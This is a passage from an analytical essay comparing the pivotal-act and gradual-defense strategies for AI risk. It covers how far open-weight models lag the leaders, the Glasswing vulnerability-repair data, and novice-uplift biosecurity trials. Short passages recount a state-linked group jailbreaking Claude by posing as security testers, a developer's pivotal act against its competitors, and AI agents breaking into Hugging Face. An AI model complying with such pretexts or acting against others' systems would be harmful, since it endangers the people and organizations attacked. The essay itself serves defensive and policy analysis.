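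Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7–10 months older at a good deal lower cost, though not the tiny fraction people had claimed. He ran a competitor and was campaigning for tighter limits on chip exports, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement and stress the danger from China. But DeepSeek had published the same qualification about cost, so readers don't have to rely on Amodei for his main point about it.

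He found R1 less impressive than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and any company with a good base model could afford that. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether or not it has ended, several Chinese companies still release good reasoning models within months of the leaders almost two years later.

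### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek's R1 is no longer current. The company released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro in August. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro in favor of the cheaper V4.1-Flash, which it said had done better in tests by several parties. It updated V4.1-Flash on October 17.

*DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives DeepSeek's own scores for the update. On one software test it scored 77, against 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was then less than three months old, and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek charges at most $1.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model writes, while Anthropic charges $25 and OpenAI $20. If accurate, DeepSeek's scores would make it a very close follower, but independent tests of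 V4 Pro in the spring are a reason not to take them at face value.

### Two, five or eight months behind

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about as good in April as American models released two months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind overall.

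CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance, and two of them use questions that are not public. As with the Epoch index, it then estimated capability and difficulty together, using this formula:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and CAISI scaled the capability scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

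The disagreement with DeepSeek comes mainly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro got 97% on one public set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On CAISI's private software test, it got 44%, while GPT-5.5 got 78%. This doesn't mean DeepSeek cheated, since any developer tends to improve its model most on the tests it can see.

CAISI took some care to be fair, though as a US agency it might like to find American models ahead. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas an earlier CAISI evaluation had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well.

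AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model that performs most like it and counting the months between their releases. The tests are 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that an AI must attack in many steps. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from February. On a simulated corporate network, where the full 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

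The longer lag on the network may matter more, because a serious attack takes many steps. AISI gives this lag less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to stay on track during a long task.

AISI also cautions that the gap may not keep narrowing, because no open-weight model had yet matched the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later results support that caution. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

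Epoch AI's general estimate is lower, partly because of how it counts. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by about three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

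Under this rule, an open-weight model has caught up once it is within the margin of error. If it must score higher, the average lag in 2026 rises from four months to six. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch index when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter rule. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the leaders' recent rate of 14 points a year.

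| Measured by | Followers and test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index, 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the strict count |
| AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025, cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | about 8 |
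| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 |

Estimates of the lag that rely on public tests are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may be an artifact, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which sometimes set up open-weight models badly. A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable summary for 2026, and I lean toward the upper half for difficult work.

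### Changes at the top

The leading American companies are much closer to each other. From February 2024 to June 2026, the developer with the top-ranked model changed 17 times, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks.

Many of these changes mean little. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took first place from OpenAI on November 18, 2025, lost it on December 11, regained it on February 19 and lost it again on March 5. The last three changes were by about one point or less, well within the margin of error, so it would be more accurate to say that two or three companies shared the lead.

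Companies that fall behind can also catch up. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), people in 2024 doubted that Anthropic could stay competitive with less computing power than its rivals, and they distrusted plans that required it to lead by six months to a year. By early 2026, its best models were about as good as OpenAI's, while Meta and xAI seemed to be struggling despite having substantially more computing power.

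A developer planning a pivotal act could therefore be wrong about being ahead. It would also have to stop several companies only weeks behind it, each with far more money and chips than DeepSeek.

### Why following is quick

Followers start from what others have published. DeepSeek's V3 model saves computing power by using only some of its specialized parts for each token, which amount to 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces this design through Google's GShard in 2020 and the Mixtral model in January 2024, the same month DeepSeek published its own version. DeepSeek then described its training method for R1 in enough detail for others to try it.

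A follower can also train its model on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Guo and colleagues made much smaller models far better at reasoning by training them on R1's outputs. A company could do the same with a competitor's outputs if it can buy access to the model. Distillation may also happen by accident. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in V3's base training, but the web pages it used contained many answers that OpenAI's models had generated, and V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

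A follower using distillation can copy only what the leader's model outputs. The Decoder suggests that this limit may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models on the hardest exploits. This is plausible, since leading companies try to stop their models from writing such exploits for customers, but the evaluation doesn't prove it.

Finally, each level of ability takes less computing power to reach over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about a sixth as much computing power for V3 as OpenAI had used 21 months earlier for GPT-4, and V3 scored 7 points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 in less than six months, with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less. These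 findings support Yudkowsky's claim that weaker and weaker groups will be able to build any given AI.

### What slows followers down

Cheaper training doesn't let followers overtake the leaders, because the leaders get the same savings and, as Amodei points out, spend them on training better models. A follower can reach last year's level for a fraction of the price and still remain a few months behind indefinitely.

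The United States has also tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting exports of advanced chips. It barred exports of Nvidia's H100 to China from the start, and barred the weaker H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, from October 2023. Amodei thought DeepSeek had a mixture of legal chips, chips bought before they were banned and some smuggled chips. He argued that the controls could never have stopped a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but that they could stop China from getting the millions he expected future models to require, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion.

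DeepSeek may be short of computing power. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours in October 2026, and that some experts blamed a lack of computing resources. Slowdowns had become more common in the preceding months. But DeepSeek's low prices also attract many customers, so the outage is weak evidence about the effect of export controls.

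Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, but the controls clearly haven't kept them a year or more behind. Meta's and xAI's difficulties suggest that a developer can have plenty of chips and still fall behind. The controls may have more effect on how many copies of a model a developer can run than on how good the model is. If two companies have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that company can do far more research, defense or damage. A lead in chips could therefore outlast a lead in model quality.

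### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Almost all of these lags run from one public release to another. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The measured lag is four months, but the leader really had the capability seven months before the follower did. In general,

real lead = measured lag + the leader's delay before release − the follower's delay before release

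DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April. People who compared R1 with o1 were therefore comparing DeepSeek's newest model with one that OpenAI had already surpassed. An updated R1 from May scored about 5 points below o3 on the Epoch index.

Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, partly because of unreleased models. This problem grew in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because it could exploit software flaws. Withholding a model probably also lengthens the real lead, since followers cannot buy its outputs to learn from, though they can still learn that such a model is possible.

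A developer planning a pivotal act could use this hidden time to prepare before rivals knew what they had to match. Defenders benefit from it only if the leading developer gives them early access.

### Five others within two years

These lags allow a rough test of Yudkowsky's guess that five other actors would follow the first within two years. Nobody has built an AI that could destroy the world, so the test uses GPT-5 as a substitute. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index in August 2025. By April 20, 2026, less than nine months later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba had all released models that scored at least as high.

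Alibaba's model beat GPT-5 by only a fraction of a point, and Moonshot's may have done worse on private tests. But even if both companies needed another year, *AGI Ruin* would have been right about the number of followers and would have overestimated how long they would take to catch up. Meta, Yudkowsky's usual example of a follower, released a model in April that scored 155, only two months after the record passed that score.

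The first AI able to overpower people might be harder to copy than today's models. It might need more chips than most followers can get, or its developer might never sell access to it. The leader might also be using AI to speed up its research. If the leader's pace doubles and the lag stays at six months, the follower will be as far behind in ability as a one-year lag would have left it before. A short lag today is therefore only moderate evidence that the lag will be short, or the gap in ability small, when such an AI is first built.

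Short lags support the premise that others will soon follow the first developer, but both camps expected that, so the lags give little reason to favor either one. The crowded field fits Christiano's expectation of a large industry slightly better than it fits Yudkowsky's expectation, as Christiano recalled it, of a small group.

Both plans have to be finished within the same few months. To carry out a pivotal act, the leader would have to align its AI, check it and use it against every serious competitor before any of them caught up. Once someone has published an equally capable open-weight model, the act would also have to work against everyone with the hardware to run a copy. Gradual strengthening doesn't require acting against all these people, but a hospital network that takes nine months to replace its vulnerable systems would not finish before the release of an open-weight model that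 could attack them.

That open-weight model might also help the hospital. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A critic quoted in the article thought people overstate this benefit, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

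## AI in cyber defense

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the new model from the public and gave it first to organizations that maintain widely used programs, to give some defenders a head start. This effort, Project Glasswing, is the nearest thing so far to a real trial of gradual strengthening, and it closely resembles what Karnofsky called defensive deployment. Anthropic has published running totals of how many flaws its models found and how many have been fixed.

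Finding flaws helps only if people also write the repairs, or patches, and install them in time.

### Earlier trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked on 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year before. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11. The average task cost about $152.

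In late 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for flaws, found an exploitable one in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers were preparing to use. A few weeks later, Google announced the agent's first 20 finds. People could easily check and repair 20 flaws, but by the following spring they had thousands to deal with.

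### Who had Mythos Preview

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), named 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

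According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video program FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The developers have since fixed both flaws.

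Anthropic then widened access in steps. On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. In August, the company let business customers scan their own code with the model's successor, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The scanning tool returns only a description of each flaw and a suggested repair, so customers cannot use it to request an attack. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals it had vetted.

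The head start was shorter than this schedule suggests. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it also planned to give to only a few companies. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that there was much of a lead to begin with, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with those other models all along. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute do suggest that Mythos Preview was better at a different skill, carrying out long attacks.

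### Found, reported and fixed

The best result came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing the browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Mozilla's Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla was unusually well placed to fix flaws because it owns the code, pays engineers to work on it and can update most users' browsers automatically.

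Six weeks after the launch, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed, so these results mostly show how many there were to find.

Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 projects. One of six outside security companies tries to reproduce each possible flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the people who maintain the project's code. Some maintainers choose to get the reports without this review. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first totals to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic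 (2026) updated them on November 2.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed after the report | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100 a month. The number of open reports roughly tripled. At the same rate, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the reports they had in November, even if Anthropic sent no more.

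These totals make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without outside review, so some of them describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the repair. Many of the reports were also less than 90 days old, and researchers customarily give a developer 90 days before they publish a flaw.

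In May, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. It didn't explain how it calculated this, but by then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out every flaw that was still unpatched and is probably much too low.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts even fewer repairs. Anthropic keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its summary page. By November he found 217, while Anthropic claimed 629, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when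 the article appeared. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about software flaws, but anyone can repeat Garrity's count. Even if Anthropic's higher number is right, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

### People are the bottleneck

The delay in fixing flaws begins before maintainers hear about them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models find. By November 2, outside companies had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known. Anthropic says many more are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

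Maintainers are short of time too. Several told Anthropic in May they were overstretched, and some asked it to slow down so they could design the repairs. Maintainers also do most of the extra work that a bad report creates. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that anyone can easily ask an AI to find a "problem" in some code, while the maintainer needs much longer to show that there isn't one.

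In October, Anthropic tried to get around its own bottleneck with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to maintainers who sign up. Professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 were good enough to report, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* calls Mythos-based scans of two Apache projects specific and well reasoned.

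Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had a worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and by November 6 had examined 34. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as flaws of low severity. He still had to read all the reports, but the result may be partly good news for defenders. People have searched curl for flaws for many years, so it may have few serious ones left, which would suggest that a program can run out of easy openings for attackers.

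The models also overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. In May, the outside companies confirmed only 1,094 of 1,752 supposedly serious flaws as serious. A count of serious flaws based only on Claude's ratings is therefore likely to be too high by 50% or more.

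By November, Anthropic's ledger marked 1,654 of 7,349 entries as duplicates. In some cases Claude may have reported the same flaw twice, but in others somebody else had found it first. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This overlap matters to Christiano's argument about free energy because, if different AIs tend to find the same flaws, repairing what Mythos Preview finds removes much of what an attacker's AI would have found. The overlap also makes it dangerous to leave a known flaw waiting for repair, since an attacker could find it in the meantime.

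Byrnes warned in 2022 that owners might not let even a well-behaved AI change their systems without approval. Glasswing faces a mild version of this problem. Anthropic requires a person to approve every repair that its scanning tool suggests, and Stenberg's experience shows why maintainers would insist on this anyway. An AI that people could trust to check and repair code alone would greatly shorten the queue, but nobody has yet shown that any model is trustworthy enough.

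### What attackers can do with similar AI

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, about a month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that result.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 might have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so either model could be much better than the other. The simulated network also had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that an AI can carry out a long, multi-step attack on a poorly defended network, but a well-defended network, such as a bank's, would be harder to attack.

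In late 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to under five months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that faster trend.

Real attackers were using AI well before Glasswing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers had tricked Claude by posing as employees of a security company who were testing defenses. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it gave outsiders few details to check.

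Anthropic noticed that campaign and could close the attackers' accounts because they were using a model on its servers. It could have done neither if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers. The date open-weight models match Mythos Preview therefore matters more to defenders than the date OpenAI matched it. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind in cyber abilities.

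### A simplified model of the race to repair

A simplified model shows how much such a lag is worth. Suppose defenders have a fixed list of flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every *m* months, and followers get an AI that can exploit them after *L* months. Then

share of flaws still open when followers arrive = 2^(−L/m)

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Followers arrive after 4 months | Followers arrive after 7 months |
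|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | about 9% |
| 6 months | about 63% | about 45% |

The share of flaws still open when the defenders' lead ends depends only on the ratio of that lead to the time they need to fix half the flaws, so fixing flaws three times as fast helps as much as tripling the lead. If defenders start with a four-month lead and need six months to fix half the flaws, three extra months of lead would reduce the share still open from 63% to 45%. Cutting the repair time to two months instead would reduce it to 25%.

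Glasswing's figures allow a rough estimate of *m* for open-source software. On May 22, maintainers had 1,499 open reports. By November 2, about 5.4 months later, they had fixed another 532 flaws. Even if all of these came from the May backlog, 967 of the 1,499, or 65%, were still open, so *m* is at least 8.5 months. In the model, that value leaves 72% of flaws open after a four-month lead and 57% after seven. If a third of the May reports were false or duplicates, the minimum falls to about 5 months, and repairs that Anthropic missed would lower it further. Six months is therefore a much more realistic figure for volunteer projects than two, although Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within weeks.

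An attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain. If a hospital's systems had ten serious flaws in April, and each has a 9% chance of still being open when followers arrive, there is about a 61% chance that at least one is. But many attacks need several flaws in a row. If an attack needs three particular flaws, and each has a 45% chance of being open, it has about a 9% chance of working. Incomplete repairs can therefore help a lot where a network has several layers of defense, but very little where one flaw lets an attacker in.

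The model leaves out some things that would make the defenders' position worse. Programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and a stronger AI will find old flaws that Mythos Preview missed. The model also counts a flaw as closed once a patch exists, even if nobody has installed it.

### Whether defenders win in the long run

Anthropic hopes Glasswing will help "to enable a permanent advantage for defenders". The argument for this is good but incomplete. A developer can search its code for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker can usually start only afterwards. One repair can protect every copy of a program, and AI can help to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of flaws. If developers did all this, attackers would have fewer and fewer openings, even if their AI were equally good.

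Some companies already seem to work this way. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. That is about 30 times as many per week as open-source maintainers later fixed through Glasswing. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

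But the advantage comes only when people install the repairs. An Anthropic researcher reported a serious flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and the developers fixed the main version in mid-October 2026. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), two of the most widely used editions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on October 31. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found that flaws typically take three months to patch, even when attackers are exploiting them. Publishing a repair can also increase the risk for anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can study the repair to work out the flaw.

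Defenders can't always keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. The November 20 edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of serious flaws in PHP and Java, which many websites and business systems depend on, leaked in consecutive months. Java's developers released a fix the same afternoon. Java users then had to find and replace every copy they ran, including copies packed inside other software, where the usual scanning tools would miss the flaw.

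Some software has no maintainer, or only one tired volunteer. Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* describes how people write small programs to solve their own problems, and businesses come to depend on them without anyone having planned it. An AI could write repairs for an abandoned program, but somebody would still need the authority to publish them, and the owners of old equipment would have to install them. Hackaday's column also covers freezers that nobody can patch. Changing such devices without their owners' consent would solve part of this problem, but it would require the kind of power over other people's computers that Yudkowsky accused Critch of being vague about.

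Defenders also have very unequal access to the best AI. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic thought "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A small clinic is unlikely to get access by lobbying. Even the free scans suit projects that are already doing well. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as built for maintainers who can keep up with the serious reports they already receive.

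Anthropic's choice of Glasswing members makes this less unfair than it sounds. It favored suppliers of software that many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. When one of these suppliers repairs a flaw, the repair also protects customers outside Glasswing, such as clinics. An incident in November 2026 shows how much depends on such suppliers. An attacker used a flaw at Optimizely, which sells software for testing websites, to put malicious code on the sites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and HSBC.

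Money could ease the shortage of people. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants that several AI and technology companies announced in March 2026 to help maintainers sort through the many reports they receive and fix the problems. Anthropic added $35 million in August, but as credits for using its models. The credits can pay for more scanning and for drafting repairs, but not for the time volunteers spend checking whether a repair breaks something else.

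The long-run claim is therefore plausible for software that somebody keeps updated, but doubtful for other software. Long-run gains would also do little to protect people in the next few years. Three security organizations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers will use AI to exploit flaws faster than organizations can patch them.

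### Can the defenders hold?

Attackers do not seem to have exploited many of the flaws that Glasswing found. Garrity reported in November that almost none of those with public identifiers were under attack. This is mildly encouraging, but attackers may not need those flaws while so many older ones remain unpatched, and most attackers did not yet have a model as good as Mythos Preview.

Open-weight models may soon match Mythos Preview. If they lag it by six to seven months, they would reach its level in October or November 2026. By then, maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the possible flaws it had found, so the head start was too short for much of the world's open-source software.

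The third crux is whether defenders can hold against attackers with similar AI. Glasswing supports Christiano in one important respect, because it shows that a leader can withhold a dangerous capability, use it for defense and share the benefits without seizing control of anything. The Firefox result also shows that a capable defender can use a short lead well. But the slow repairs elsewhere fit Byrnes's and Yudkowsky's expectations better than Christiano's, and should make people moderately less confident that defenders will hold over the next few years. This evidence is limited because the main obstacle so far has been a shortage of people to check and install repairs, which might be solved by more money or by AI that people can trust to do the checking.

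Success in repairing software would also be weak evidence that people could defend against an AI with other ways to do harm. A hospital with flawless software could still lose its records if an AI phoned an employee, imitated the director's voice and asked for a password. Mythos Preview helped one Glasswing partner bank detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer that someone had tried to arrange by breaking into a customer's email account and making fake phone calls. AI can therefore help defend against deception too, but no software update can make every employee immune to persuasion.

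Better software would not necessarily stop the AI in Yudkowsky's protein example, because it uses ordinary services as their owners intended. Defending people against a biological weapon is also much slower than repairing a browser. Mozilla can copy a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, while a vaccine maker has to test and manufacture every dose, and then people have to agree to take it.

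## AI in biosecurity

In biology, physical work slows both attackers and defenders. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus has to obtain materials and succeed at delicate laboratory work, which a hacker never has to do. But defenders have to notice an outbreak before they can begin the slow work of making and distributing a vaccine. Better air filters would work even against a virus nobody has seen, but workers have to install them building by building.

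AI mostly speeds up the parts of this work that people do on computers. Take an imaginary vaccine that needs 4 weeks of design and 46 weeks of testing, manufacturing and delivery. If AI makes the design ten times as fast, then

total time = 4 ÷ 10 + 46 = 46.4 weeks

which is only 7% less than before. AI may also shorten the other 46 weeks, for example by picking candidates that are more likely to pass their trials, but it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond sooner. Gradual strengthening therefore works in biology only if defenders finish enough of their physical work before AI makes the attackers' work much easier.

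### What novices managed in a laboratory

The most direct evidence about attackers comes from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of *uplift*, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI help than without it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the public versions' safety filters.

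For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

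The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be from 15% to 52%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

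That main result is weak evidence too. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would have detected no effect 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect. Someone who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should therefore be only about 60% confident, after seeing the result, that AI had no effect. The trial is better evidence against a tripling of the odds, which it had a 73% chance of detecting.

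The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker would. Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so even a large uplift would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

### Why other evidence looked more alarming

AI models do far better on written questions. The non-profit SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about why experiments fail. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices who used AI scored 28%, and recent AI models on their own scored 55–61%.

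If the novices had copied down good answers, they would have scored about as well as the models, but roughly half of the models' ability did not carry over to them. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because experts write test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

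Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many novices had used unworkable plans. This is more worrying than if they had failed mainly for lack of hands-on skill, which better AI advice might not fix. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished, so the rest seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. As many as 41% of people with a workable plan may therefore have succeeded at the hands-on part, about twice the 21% that the first count implied.

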